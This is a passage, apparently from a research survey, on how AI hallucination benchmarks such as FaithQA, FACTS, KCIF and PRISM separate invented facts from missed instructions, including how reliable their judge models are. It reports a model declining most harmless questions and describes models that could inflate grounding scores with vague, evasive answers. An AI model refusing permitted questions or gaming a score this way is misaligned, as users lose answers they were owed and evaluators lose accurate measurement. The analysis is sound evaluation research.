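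The FaithQA benchmark has 20,068 queries. About 5,000 are meant to provoke omissions by asking for lists of facts, stories or poems that satisfy several conditions. The other 15,000, approximately, are meant to provoke misinterpretation. Each of these requires three texts but supplies only two, and the model should point out that one is missing. In one example, the user asks how the first article contradicts the second and is supported by the third, but does not provide the third. GPT-4o summarised a third article that did not exist. In another, the user asks how well a response answers a query but does not include the query, and GPT-4o assessed how well the response summarised an article. GPT-4o handled only 6% to 12% of the misinterpretation queries without error, depending on the task.

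The invented article would be a hallucination under almost any definition, because nothing the user supplied supports it. The dispute is about omissions and cases like the second example, where the model does a different task without saying so.

### The Constraint Score

To grade an answer, Hao and colleagues split the query into small requirements and have GPT-4o judge whether the answer meets each one, using the query itself as the reference.

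1. The judge checks that the query comes with all the material it needs. If something is missing, it asks for clarification and stops.
2. It splits the query into constraints and sorts them into three levels. Location, time, subject and action are mandatory and have a weight of 3. Qualifiers and quantities are important and have a weight of 2. Everything else, including exclusions, is optional and has a weight of 1.
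3. It decides whether the answer satisfies each constraint, yes or no.
4. The satisfied weight, divided by the total weight and multiplied by 10, gives the Constraint Score:

CS = 10 × (3s_m + 2s_i + s_o) / (3n_m + 2n_i + n_o)

Here n is the number of constraints at each level (mandatory, important, optional) and s is the number satisfied.

The explorer query asks for three Europeans who sailed round the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. Suppose a model names Juan Sebastián Elcano, Olivier van Noort and Francis Drake. All three made the voyage in the 16th century or soon after, but Drake was born in England. A judge could split the query and grade the answer like this:

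| Constraint | Level | Weight | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are explorers | Mandatory (subject) | 3 | Yes |
| They are European | Mandatory (location) | 3 | Yes |
| They sailed round the world | Mandatory (action) | 3 | Yes |
| They did so before the 18th century | Mandatory (time) | 3 | Yes |
| There are three of them | Important (quantity) | 2 | Yes |
| None was born in England or Portugal | Optional (exclusion) | 1 | No |

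The score is 10 × 14/15, or 9.3. Hao and colleagues interpret scores of 9 or more as strong adherence, so this answer qualifies even though one of its three names is useless to the user. They also report the share of "perfect" answers, which score exactly 10, and under that measure the same answer counts as hallucinated.

The score also depends on how the judge classifies the exclusion. Place of birth is arguably a location, which would make the constraint mandatory and lower the score to 10 × 14/17, or 8.2. Hao and colleagues chose the weights by intuition, partly to offset how numerous mandatory constraints are. But giving these constraints the highest weight makes them dominate the score even more.

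A larger problem with using the Constraint Score to measure hallucination is that it measures instruction following, so it can miss invented facts. A model could replace Drake with a valid explorer and then make up a shipwreck for van Noort. The answer would satisfy all six constraints, score 10, and count as free of hallucination.

The score doesn't separate omission from misinterpretation either. An unsatisfied constraint lowers the score by the same amount whether the model ignored the constraint or replaced it with another. Hao and colleagues separate the two errors mainly by designing different tasks to provoke each one.

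### Comparison with a plain judge

Hao and colleagues compared the Constraint Score with a simpler judge, also GPT-4o, which rated from 1 to 10 how well an answer addressed the query. Its prompt explained the three levels of constraint and both kinds of intent hallucination, but the judge gave its rating without using a formula. They ran this judge twice on each answer, repeating until the two ratings matched.

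Five paid students rated 1,000 answers, half to factual questions and half to creative writing tasks. The mean squared difference from their ratings was 0.50 for the Constraint Score (a typical error of about 0.7 points) and 4.72 for the plain judge (about 2.2 points).

Hao and colleagues conclude that the plain judge is biased, but bias explains little of the gap. The plain judge's ratings were 0.73 points too low on average, and the Constraint Score was 0.47 points too high. Without those offsets, the typical error is still about 2.0 points for the plain judge and 0.5 for the Constraint Score, so the plain judge's main weakness is that its ratings scatter widely around the human ones.

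The comparison also favours the Constraint Score by design, because the students had to calculate their ratings from a list of constraints using the same formula. The result shows that GPT-4o can fill in this checklist much as people do, but not that the checklist reflects how badly an answer fails the user. Students giving an overall impression might have rated the Drake answer well below 9.3. The sample also contained no misinterpretation tasks, so the human check covers only the part of the benchmark that aims to provoke omissions.

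Because GPT-4o graded its own answers as well as other models', Hao and colleagues repeated the grading of 500 examples with Claude 3 as the judge. The models' relative performance was similar under both judges, with a correlation of 0.93. GPT-4o favouring its own answers is therefore unlikely to explain the results, though both judges could miss the same errors.

### The case for a narrower definition

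Bang and colleagues distinguish hallucination from factuality and criticise Huang and colleagues for merging the two. They don't specifically object to the instruction inconsistency category, and they never discuss an accurate answer that skips a constraint.

The Drake answer agrees with what a model would have learned from its training data, so it is not an extrinsic hallucination. It could be an intrinsic one, which is a conflict with the input, because offering Drake as an answer conflicts with the query even though each statement about him is compatible with it. Bang and colleagues might therefore count it as a hallucination, as they do the answer "Paris" in their example about the Olympics on Mars.

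However, their new tests would not catch it. In LongWiki, which asks for paragraph-length answers, a judge splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, and the Drake answer would score 100%. A separate recall measure gives credit for up to 32 supported claims, so an answer that is too short gets a lower recall score but is not counted as more hallucinated.

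Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for narrowing the term differently, to incorrect answers that the model gives without expressing uncertainty. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 40% defined it as any factual error, 35% as a confident error, 21% as unfaithfulness to a supplied text and 4% as inconsistency within one response. Their categories did not include missed instructions. They conclude that most of these papers measure a single undifferentiated error rate. They also surveyed 24 first authors in the field. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

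Their classification of the Drake answer would depend on what "incorrect" means. Their experiments use trivia questions with one correct answer, so they would presumably count a true statement that answers a different question as incorrect, and as a hallucination if the model stated it confidently. They would then rephrase the question several times. If any version produced a correct answer, they would call the error a "semantic illusion", and if none did and the model never expressed uncertainty, a "confabulation". The term "semantic illusion" comes from a well-known trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's. Skipping the words "not born in England" looks like a similar mistake, and rephrasing would help to show whether the model could have named a valid explorer.

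Kim and colleagues also inadvertently repeat the confusion they criticise. They include the Constraint Score when they test 14 hallucination methods on trivia questions. That method looks for skipped constraints, and a question with a single short answer has few to skip, so trivia is a poor test of it. The comparison makes sense only because skipped constraints and factual errors are both called hallucinations.

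Counting refusals as hallucinations can reverse which of two models looks better, even on the same outputs. Bang and colleagues gave models short factual questions based on Wikipedia, which the models should have been able to answer. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83.1% of them and hallucinated in 48.4% of the answers it did give, which is 8.2% of all questions. GPT-4o declined only 4.1% and hallucinated on 43.3% of all questions. If declining a harmless question counts as a missed instruction, and a missed instruction counts as a hallucination, the rates become 91.3% for Llama and 47.4% for GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues probably wouldn't want to count an honest "I don't know", since they list the inability to decline as a cause of hallucination. But their definition exempts a departure from instructions only when it serves safety.

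### The same answers under both definitions

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 10 contain invented claims and 20 others are accurate but skip a constraint, as the Drake answer does. The hallucination rate is 30% under the broad definition and 10% under the narrow one. If retraining fixes all 20 skipped constraints, the broad rate falls to 10% and the narrow rate stays at 10%. Someone who saw only the broad rate might conclude that the model now invents less.

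FaithQA allows a rough version of this comparison with real answers, because Hao and colleagues also checked the facts in the answers that scored below 10. However, their paper is inconsistent about what the published figure measures. They define it as the share of these answers that are factually accurate, but in the discussion they treat a low figure as a sign that factual errors are rare, which makes sense only if it is the share with errors. The table gives both readings for the easier questions about culture, as percentages of all answers.

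| Model | Flagged by the Constraint Score | Flagged and factually wrong, by the definition | Flagged and factually wrong, by the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59 | 11 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43 | 7 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | 37 | 18 |

The reading in the last column is more plausible, because the other would mean that Llama 3 8B makes far fewer factual errors than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice hardly matters for GPT-4o, since about half of its flagged answers are factually accurate on either reading. Some models change rank between the broad and narrow measures whichever reading is right. GPT-4o mini does worse than GPT-4o on the broad measure and better on the narrow one if we follow the paper's definition, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves from third place to first if we follow its discussion.

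These narrow rates are approximate. The fact check covered only flagged answers, so it missed any false details in answers that satisfied every constraint. It also checked whether an answer left out factual information that the query required, so some of the "factual errors" may be omissions.

The broad definition is easier to defend for some constraints than for others. Including Drake in a list of explorers born outside England and Portugal implies that he was born somewhere else, which is false. A reader who trusts the list will be misled, just as if the model had invented a birthplace, so calling the answer a hallucination is defensible. A fourth or fifth bullet in a summary breaks a length limit but implies nothing false about the company, so calling it a hallucination stretches the term.

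Even for Drake, the narrow definition is more useful for deciding what to fix, since giving a model an encyclopedia may not help much if it already mentions Magellan's Portuguese origin and lists him anyway. A study can use the broad definition and still keep this information if it publishes a separate rate for each type, as the categories in *HAD* would allow, so that readers can subtract the missed instructions.

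## Two separate judgments instead of one label: the FACTS benchmarks

An evaluator can separate missed instructions from hallucinations by asking the judge separately whether the answer does what the user asked and whether the reference supports its content. The FACTS benchmarks, from Google DeepMind, Google Research and the data-science platform Kaggle, work this way. FACTS Grounding tests answers about documents, and FACTS Multimodal tests answers about images. In each benchmark, an answer counts towards the final score only if it passes both checks.

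### How FACTS Grounding works

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original benchmark, which has 1,719 test prompts written by people. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words), a user request that the document can answer, and a system instruction that usually tells the model to rely on the document alone. The requests include questions, summaries and rewriting tasks, but none require creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge. About half of the prompts are public, and the rest are private to make the leaderboard harder to game.

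Scoring takes four steps:

1. The model under test writes a response to the prompt.
2. Three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each decide whether the response is grounded. The reference is the prompt, which in practice mostly means the document. One unsupported claim is enough to fail the whole response.
3. The same three models, using a different prompt, each decide whether the response sufficiently addresses the request. This is the eligibility check. If all three say no, the response is ineligible.
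4. Each judge's score is the share of responses that it found grounded and that the panel did not disqualify. The final score is the average over the three judges and over the public and private prompts.

Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Grounding* (2024), puts the eligibility check before the grounding check. The order doesn't affect the final score, because a response has to pass both.

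### Why grounding alone was not enough

In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, the document is a company's annual financial report, and the user asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports that sentence, so a grounding judge should pass it, but the user still doesn't know why revenue fell. In another example, the user asks what caused the Great Depression, and the response says only that it was a difficult time with many causes and effects.

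A model could therefore raise its grounding score by giving less information. A short, vague response makes few claims that could be wrong, and a response that contains only greetings and disclaimers makes none. Jacovi and colleagues added the eligibility check to keep such responses from scoring well.

The FACTS benchmarks count ineligible responses as "inaccurate", an odd word for the sentence about the third quarter, which contains nothing false. The final score is better understood as the share of responses that are both grounded and responsive.

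### What each judge sees

The prompt for the eligibility check tells the judge to list the user's instructions, including any implied by the type of task, and rank them by importance. The judge then checks the response against each instruction and does the same for a "baseline" response, which it uses to calibrate its judgment. Jacovi and colleagues do not explain where the baseline comes from. The judge then rates the response "No Issues", "Minor Issue(s)" or "Major Issue(s)", and only "Major Issue(s)" counts as a vote to disqualify the response.

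Jacovi and colleagues tested this prompt with and without the document. All three judges matched human labels better without the document, so the benchmark gives its eligibility judges the user's request but not the document. This helps separate the two errors. If a response gives three specific but invented reasons for the fall in revenue, the eligibility judge cannot detect the invention and should pass the response, while the grounding judge should fail it. In the Continual-NExT text prompt, by contrast, one judge is given the correct answer and has to decide whether a wrong answer also breaks the instruction.

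The drawback is that the eligibility judge can't tell whether a response covers the document's main points. If the report gives four reasons for the fall in revenue and the response mentions only the least important one, the baseline response is the judge's only clue that anything is missing.

Both checks may miss violations of formatting instructions. In one prompt, the system instruction asks for headed sections with exactly three bullet points each, and the user asks "which famous economists are mentioned?" The paper says the two versions of the eligibility prompt contain either the user request only or the full prompt. If "user request only" also leaves out the system instruction, as that wording suggests, the eligibility judge doesn't receive the formatting requirements. The grounding judge isn't asked to check them, so a plain list of the right economists would then pass both checks.

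Even when the request itself sets the limit, as with the summary in three bullet points, a judge could consider two extra bullets minor. The eligibility check is therefore much narrower than a general test of instruction following.

### Testing the grounding judges

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven grounding prompts on 402 responses with human labels, and kept the prompt with the highest macro-F1 for each judge. GPT-4o accepted as grounded 94% of the responses that people had found ungrounded when it gave one verdict on the whole response, but only 32% when it had to label every sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support.

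The table shows the chosen combinations, with macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Ungrounded responses it passed | Grounded responses it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.5 | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7 | 32% | 17% |

The three macro-F1 scores are almost equal, but the judges make different mistakes. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepts more than half of the ungrounded responses. GPT-4o catches about two thirds of them but also rejects one in six grounded responses.

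The published rates fit a sample of 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded responses (406 in total, slightly more than the stated 402). On that sample, a judge that labeled every response grounded would agree with people more often than the chosen versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do, but its macro-F1 would be only 46. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same rates, is between 0.40 and 0.43 for the three judges. That is well above chance, but still much lower than an evaluator would want before trusting a verdict on any single response.

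These figures are probably slightly too high, because Jacovi and colleagues chose each prompt using the same responses on which they report its score. The sample had only 62 ungrounded responses, so a few different verdicts could also have changed which prompt they chose.

### Testing the eligibility judges

For the eligibility check, Jacovi and colleagues used a separate set of 450 labelled responses. The judges did worse on it.

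| Judge | Macro-F1 | Ineligible responses it missed | Eligible responses it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.9 | 63% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.3 | 74% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 55.2 | 81% | 5% |

Jacovi and colleagues report false-positive and false-negative rates without saying which label is positive. The rates fit 150 positives and 300 negatives, and the last two columns of the table rely on inferring that the positives are the ineligible responses. However, the paper's caption describes the task as detecting eligible responses, which suggests the opposite.

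The reading in the table is much more plausible than one in which the positives are the eligible responses. If they were, the three judges would have rejected 63%, 74% and 81% of the eligible responses. Rates that high must overlap, so all three judges would have agreed to reject at least 17% of the eligible responses. That would lower the leaderboard scores by far more than the few points the panel actually takes off.

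Kappa does not depend on which label is called positive, so it is the same on either reading. It is 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.17 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so these judges are only modestly better than chance. A judge that never disqualified anything would have a macro-F1 of 40.

The judges disqualified responses less often when they were given the document. Gemini 1.5 Pro then missed 92% of the ineligible responses, and GPT-4o missed 89%. A long document may draw the judge's attention away from the request, though Jacovi and colleagues do not explain the result.

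### Why all three judges must agree

The panel disqualifies a response only if all three judges find it ineligible, so it cannot catch more than its most lenient judge. GPT-4o caught 29 of the 150 ineligible responses, so the panel caught at most 29 and missed at least 121 (81%). If the judges' errors were independent, the panel would have caught only about 3, but judges tend to make the same errors, so the true number is probably higher.

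In return, the panel wrongly disqualifies at most 16 of the 300 eligible responses, or 5%, the same number as the judge that made the fewest such errors. If one judge's vote were enough to disqualify a response, the panel would catch at least 37% of the ineligible responses but wrongly disqualify at least 16% of the eligible ones.

Jacovi and colleagues chose unanimity because they wanted the benchmark to focus on grounding and the eligibility check to remove only the worst responses. This is reasonable for a grounding benchmark, since every wrong disqualification would lower a model's score for a fault unrelated to grounding. But it also means that a low disqualification rate is weak evidence that a model does what users ask.

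The panel may do better on blatant evasions than on the test set as a whole. The sentence about "challenges in Q3" is easy to recognise as a non-answer, but many of the 150 ineligible responses may have been less obvious. Jacovi and colleagues do not report how often the panel catches the kind of evasion the check was designed to stop.

### How much the check changes the scores

Jacovi and colleagues report that disqualifying ineligible responses lowers scores by 1% to 5%. The published scores, averaged over judges and prompts, fall by 0.4 to 2.9 points. The table shows five of the nine models.

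| Model | Grounded (%) | Grounded and not disqualified (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 | 0.4 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash drops from first place to second after the check. The top two models were 0.2 points apart before it and 0.7 points apart after it. Both gaps are within the margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the change in first place may be due to chance.

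The difference column gives only the share of responses that were grounded but ineligible. A response that is both ungrounded and ineligible has already failed the grounding check, so disqualifying it doesn't lower the score further. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, 82.9% of responses passed both checks, 2.9% failed only the eligibility check, and 14.2% contained something ungrounded, whether or not they also missed the request. Although the judges return separate verdicts, the published scores count responses with both faults as hallucinations, the opposite of what Continual-NExT does. Publishing the total share of ineligible responses would have let readers work out how many had both faults.

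### Judges that grade their own answers

Several of the tested models were also judges. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges partly because they found that models generally rated their own outputs higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average. With three judges, a model's own ratings make up a third of its grounding score, so a preference of that size would raise the score by about one point.

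The judges differ from each other by much more than that. On the public prompts, before any disqualifications, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated 91.4% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's responses as grounded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84.9% and GPT-4o 82.0%. These differences have little effect on a ranking if every model faces the same three judges, but they matter a great deal if the score is read as a hallucination rate, which would be 8.6% according to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 18.0% according to GPT-4o.

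### Version 2

In December 2025, FACTS Grounding became part of a suite of four benchmarks, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). The other three test answers about images, answers from memory and answers found through web search. Version 2 keeps the prompts and the two checks but replaces the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which use a slightly modified grounding prompt.

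The new grounding judges have a macro-F1 of about 65, compared with about 70 for the old ones. These scores are not directly comparable because Cheng and colleagues tested the new judges on a different set of 320 labelled responses. They also ran the old judges on the new set, which allows a fair comparison. The error rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Grounding prompt | Macro-F1 | Ungrounded responses it passed | Grounded responses it failed |
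|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Version 2 | 65.3 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | Version 2 | 65.2 | 32% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Version 1 | 59.7 | 71% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Version 1 | 56.9 | 85% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Version 1 | 53.2 | 72% | 21% |

On the same responses, the new judges score 5 to 12 points higher in macro-F1 than the old ones. The old judges scored 10 to 17 points lower on the new set than on the old one, so a judge's macro-F1 depends as much on the responses it grades as on the judge. The new judges are still far from reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash passes about half of the ungrounded responses, and GPT-5 rejects more than a quarter of the grounded ones.

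The best candidates also had similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt scored 64.9, less than half a point behind the two winners, on a sample with only 68 ungrounded responses.

Cheng and colleagues use the same two models for the eligibility check, but they don't publish a test of how well the models do this or say how the two verdicts are combined. If disqualification still requires all judges to agree, it now takes two matching verdicts instead of three, which would make disqualification easier if the judges were no more lenient than before.

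Their paper gives each model's grounding score only after disqualification. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%, while OpenAI's o3 has 36.2%. Readers can't tell whether o3's low score came from ungrounded claims or from evasive responses, because the paper, unlike version 1, doesn't give scores from before disqualification.

The top three models in that list belong to the same two families as the judges, whereas the panel no longer includes one of Anthropic's Claude models. Cheng and colleagues do not report a new measurement of self-preference. If it were still about 3%, it would add roughly 1.6 points to the score of a model that served as one of the two judges. The best Claude model, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 62.1%, 7.5 points behind GPT-5, so self-preference of that size could explain only part of the gap.

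### The current leaderboard

Version 2 has replaced the original benchmark, according to Google DeepMind's evaluations page, *Evals*. Kaggle holds the private prompts, tests the models and publishes the results, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). In March 2026 the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first in the suite, averaging 67.71% over the four benchmarks. That is slightly lower than the 68.8% that Cheng and colleagues had published for Gemini 3 Pro, so scores from the paper and the live leaderboard may not be directly comparable.

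Other researchers run the public prompts with their own judges. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting frontier models through continual learning, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It keeps the unanimity rule, so a response is ineligible only if all three judges reject it. Given how far judges differ on the same responses, the same model's FACTS Grounding scores from this panel and Kaggle's could easily be several points apart.

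### Two verdicts on answers about images

FACTS Multimodal applies the same idea to about 1,500 questions about pictures. The models answer in text and do not generate images. For each question, human annotators wrote a list of relevant facts and marked some of them as essential to a good answer. A judge then gives two verdicts:

- Coverage: the answer includes the essential facts.
- No contradiction: nothing in the answer conflicts with the listed facts, common knowledge or the image.

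An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both. Three of Cheng and colleagues' examples show how the verdicts come apart.

The first is a photo of a mural that displays the letters A to I. A model's description includes all four essential facts, so it passes on coverage. But it says the artist's name appears in white in the corner of the mural, when the name is in black text below the mural. The description fails on contradiction because of a detail the annotators considered non-essential.

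In the next example, the user asks what genus a butterfly belongs to. The right answer is *Racta*, but the model answers *Thymelicus*. This one mistake fails both checks because it omits the only essential fact and also contradicts it. Separate verdicts record both failures, though they don't remove the overlap between the checks. Substitutions in Continual-NExT, such as red jeans where the caption asked for blue, likewise omit what was requested and contradict it.

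The last example is a photo of a locomotive, with a question about what it is and when it was introduced. The model identifies the locomotive but gives the wrong year, so it covers one of two essential facts and contradicts the other. It also adds that a Mexican railway bought this locomotive in 1964, a date not on the annotators' list.

FACTS Grounding requires support for every claim, while FACTS Multimodal only requires that a claim not conflict with what the judge can check. An invented purchase date could pass if nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge contradicted it. The no-contradiction verdict therefore catches false details more reliably than unsupported ones and is a weaker test for hallucination than the grounding check.

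Coverage only partly tests instruction following. It would catch an evasive answer about the locomotive, but not a long answer to a user who had asked for one sentence.

### Testing the multimodal judge

Cheng and colleagues compared both verdicts with human labels. For coverage, people marked whether the answer contained each essential fact. The share of facts that the judge marked as covered had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the share that people marked. When Cheng and colleagues converted these shares to pass or fail, with a threshold of half the essential facts, the judge's macro-F1 was 72.3. For contradictions, people checked the answers sentence by sentence, and the judge's macro-F1 was 78.2.

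| | Coverage | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| Faulty answers the judge caught | 83% | 78% |
| Good answers the judge failed | 36% | 18% |
| Share of the judge's fail verdicts that people confirmed | 65% | 63% |

This judge tends to be too strict. It catches most incomplete answers, but it also fails more than a third of the answers that people considered complete. The eligibility judges in FACTS Grounding, by contrast, missed most ineligible answers. One likely reason is that the multimodal judge has a list of facts to look for, while the eligibility judges have to determine what a sufficient answer would contain. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

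### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro change places

Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than GPT-5 on coverage (68.4% against 59.9%) but lower on avoiding contradictions (57.3% against 64.7%). Cheng and colleagues see the same pattern across the two model families, with Gemini models including more of what the user needs and GPT models making fewer false statements. Answer length may contribute to this pattern, since a longer answer has more chances both to cover an essential fact and to get something wrong.

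Cheng and colleagues report the share of answers that pass each judgment and the share that pass both, so subtraction gives the share with each combination of verdicts. For GPT-5, 59.9% of answers pass on coverage and 44.1% pass on both, so 15.8% are complete but contain a contradiction.

| Share of answers (%) | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both checks | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| Incomplete, no contradiction | 20.6 | 11.2 |
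| Complete, with a contradiction | 15.8 | 22.3 |
| Incomplete and with a contradiction | 19.5 | 20.4 |

About a fifth of each model's answers have both faults, and a judge limited to one label could record only one of them. The separate verdicts also suggest that GPT-5 would gain most from including more of the essential facts, and Gemini 3 Pro from making fewer false statements.

Chance is unlikely to explain gaps as large as 8.5 and 7.4 points on a test with 1,500 questions, but the judge could be treating the two models' styles differently. Cheng and colleagues do not name the judge model used here or report its agreement with people separately for each tested model.

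The final accuracy score counts all three kinds of failure alike. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 fail in different ways but score 46.1% and 44.1%, a difference within the margin of error of about 3.6 points. The suite's overall score averages this accuracy score with the results for documents, memory and web search, so it doesn't show which error a model tends to make.

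## Building tests that reveal which error occurred

The FACTS judges grade free text, where nobody can predict exactly what a wrong answer will look like. Other researchers choose tasks with known answers, so that a wrong answer shows which error occurred. Some list the likely wrong outputs for each question in advance, and others give each type of error its own set of questions.

### Listing the wrong outputs in advance

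*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) takes multiple-choice questions from five existing tests and adds instructions that change how the model must give its answer. In one question, John can't hear an alarm clock because he is sleeping with a headphone on, and the model must choose which of the two is closer. Option A, "headphone", is correct, and option B is "clock". The added instruction might be to print the text of the correct answer in reverse, without the option letter. A program can work out the main possible outputs before any model is given the question.

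| Output | Option | Instruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| enohpdaeh | Right | Followed | None |
| headphone | Right | Ignored | Instruction |
| A | Right | Ignored | Instruction |
| kcolc | Wrong | Followed | Knowledge |
| clock | Wrong | Ignored | Both |
| B | Wrong | Ignored | Both |

The stored answer is the reference for the content. "Knowledge error" here includes faulty reasoning, since choosing the headphone requires more common sense than knowledge.

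Murthy and colleagues built the set of knowledge errors by listing every wrong option, as a letter and as text, along with the result of correctly applying the instruction to it. For the set of instruction errors, they looked at some real outputs and listed mistakes a model might make. These include giving the letter, giving any option unchanged, and following the instruction imperfectly, such as starting with a lower-case letter when the text should alternate between upper and lower case, starting with a capital.

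The two sets overlap by design. When Gemma-2-9B had to capitalise the answer to the question about John, it wrote "clock", which is in both sets. Continual-NExT would record this as an instruction failure only.

KCIF's design also avoids an ambiguity in Continual-NExT, where any wrong answer could count as a failure to follow the instruction to answer the question. In KCIF, the option the model chooses shows whether it knew the answer, and the form of its output shows whether it followed the added instruction.

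Such a test works only if its instructions are clear. Two computer scientists followed 75 of them by hand and gave the same output for 93%. One was right 99% of the time and the other 95%. Their only instruction-following error was rounding a number instead of truncating it to two decimal places.

### Errors outside the lists

Murthy and colleagues could classify about 80% of errors automatically. A reversal of "headphone" with two letters swapped, such as "enohpdeah", is in neither list. The lists also don't cover instructions that operate on several options at once, such as sorting the incorrect options.

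Murthy and colleagues suggest that a large number of unclassified errors probably indicates more severe failures to follow instructions. This is plausible when a model writes something unrelated to the task. But they also mention models that produce reasoning but no final answer, and each model could output at most 1,024 tokens. A model that reaches that limit in the middle of a calculation may have failed at the mathematics rather than at following instructions.

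The interpretation matters because the unclassified share is large. Suppose 100 incorrect outputs include 45 with only instruction errors, 25 with only knowledge errors, 10 with both and 20 that fit neither list. Instruction errors then affect 55 outputs if none of the unclassified ones contain any, and 75 if all of them do. The range can be much wider for small models. Llama-3.2-1B made unclassified errors on nearly 48% of all text-manipulation tasks.

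The model scores are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, GPT-4o chose the right letter for 81% of questions but averaged about 52% on tasks that required it to change the answer or use the list of options.

### Did the model lack the knowledge?

Even an ordinary knowledge test contains an instruction about the form of the answer. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they are meant to, found that 21.1% of the benchmarks it reviewed require specific output formats that can be difficult for models. It recommends testing subtasks such as formatting separately to get a baseline.

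KCIF has two baselines, which ask only for the letter or the text of the right option. They can show when the label "knowledge error" is misleading. If a model correctly answers "A" when asked for the letter but gives "kcolc", a wrong option reversed, when asked to reverse the text, KCIF would count the second answer as a knowledge error. But the model probably knew the answer, and the extra instruction interfered.

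KCIF provides some evidence of such interference. It includes instructions that should have no effect, such as one to write the answer in words if it is a number, when the answer is "headphone". On most instructions of this type, the accuracy of the frontier models of the time fell by 10–15%. Some of these failures may have been errors of form, but the result shows that adding an instruction that doesn't apply can make a model do worse on a question.

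### Errors that cancel out

A simpler design changes the instruction so that the ordinary correct answer no longer follows it. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests small language models with instructions to choose an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a mathematics problem. It then scores the outputs against the ordinary answers, so a high score means the model ignored the changed instruction.

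This test detects a model that knows the answer but ignores the instruction, but two errors can cancel out. If a review is positive and the instruction asks for the opposite sentiment, the expected output is "negative". A model that ignores the instruction and misreads the review will also output "negative". The multiple-choice version has a similar problem, because choosing a wrong option could mean that the model followed the instruction or didn't know the answer.

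Reversing "headphone" avoids this because each combination of option and form gives a different output. Some of KCIF's other instructions could still let two errors cancel out. If the right option is 12, another option is 13, and the instruction is to add one, a model that chooses 13 and ignores the instruction still gives the expected output, 13. An evaluator can find such cases before the test by checking whether the expected output also appears in one of the error sets.

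Tests for programming tasks can also use known outputs. *PACIFIC* generates tests of whether a model can follow instructions and trace what code does without running it, then compares each output with an expected output fixed in advance.

### A separate set of questions for each failure

In *PRISM*, Wu and colleagues identify the type of error from the question instead of the output. They divide 9,448 questions into four subsets, each meant to test, as far as possible, only one type of failure.

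| Failure | Definition | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | The model has learned something false or outdated | Explain the real origin of the word "gringo" | 1,933 |
| Knowledge missing | The model never learned the information | Give the transcript of a closed-door UN meeting | 2,078 |
| Reasoning error | The model has the facts but combines them wrongly | Decide which of two attacks in a news report caused more casualties | 2,995 |
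| Instruction-following error | The model has the right knowledge and reasoning but breaks an explicit constraint | Produce JSON with a given structure | 2,442 |

For the reasoning subset, Wu and colleagues chose problems that supply the facts the model needs, so that gaps in its memory matter less. For the missing-knowledge subset, they used private information, invented entities and news from March to November 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. The expected answer to many of these questions is "No_Info".

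The question set began as 33,334 candidates. Cleaning and a series of model-run steps reduced these to 14,582. In one step, a model read each question and chose the type of mistake another model would most likely make on it. In another, a model scored how cleanly each question targeted a single type of mistake. Eighty experts then reviewed the remaining questions in two panels, one for the two knowledge subsets and one for reasoning and instructions. Among other things, they checked whether the main difficulty of each question came from the failure it was supposed to test.

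PRISM therefore still relies on a model to choose a category, but the model classifies each question before anyone answers it. Every failure on that question then counts as the assigned type. If an answer both breaks a constraint and invents a fact, its label depends on the subset the question came from.

### How PRISM grades answers

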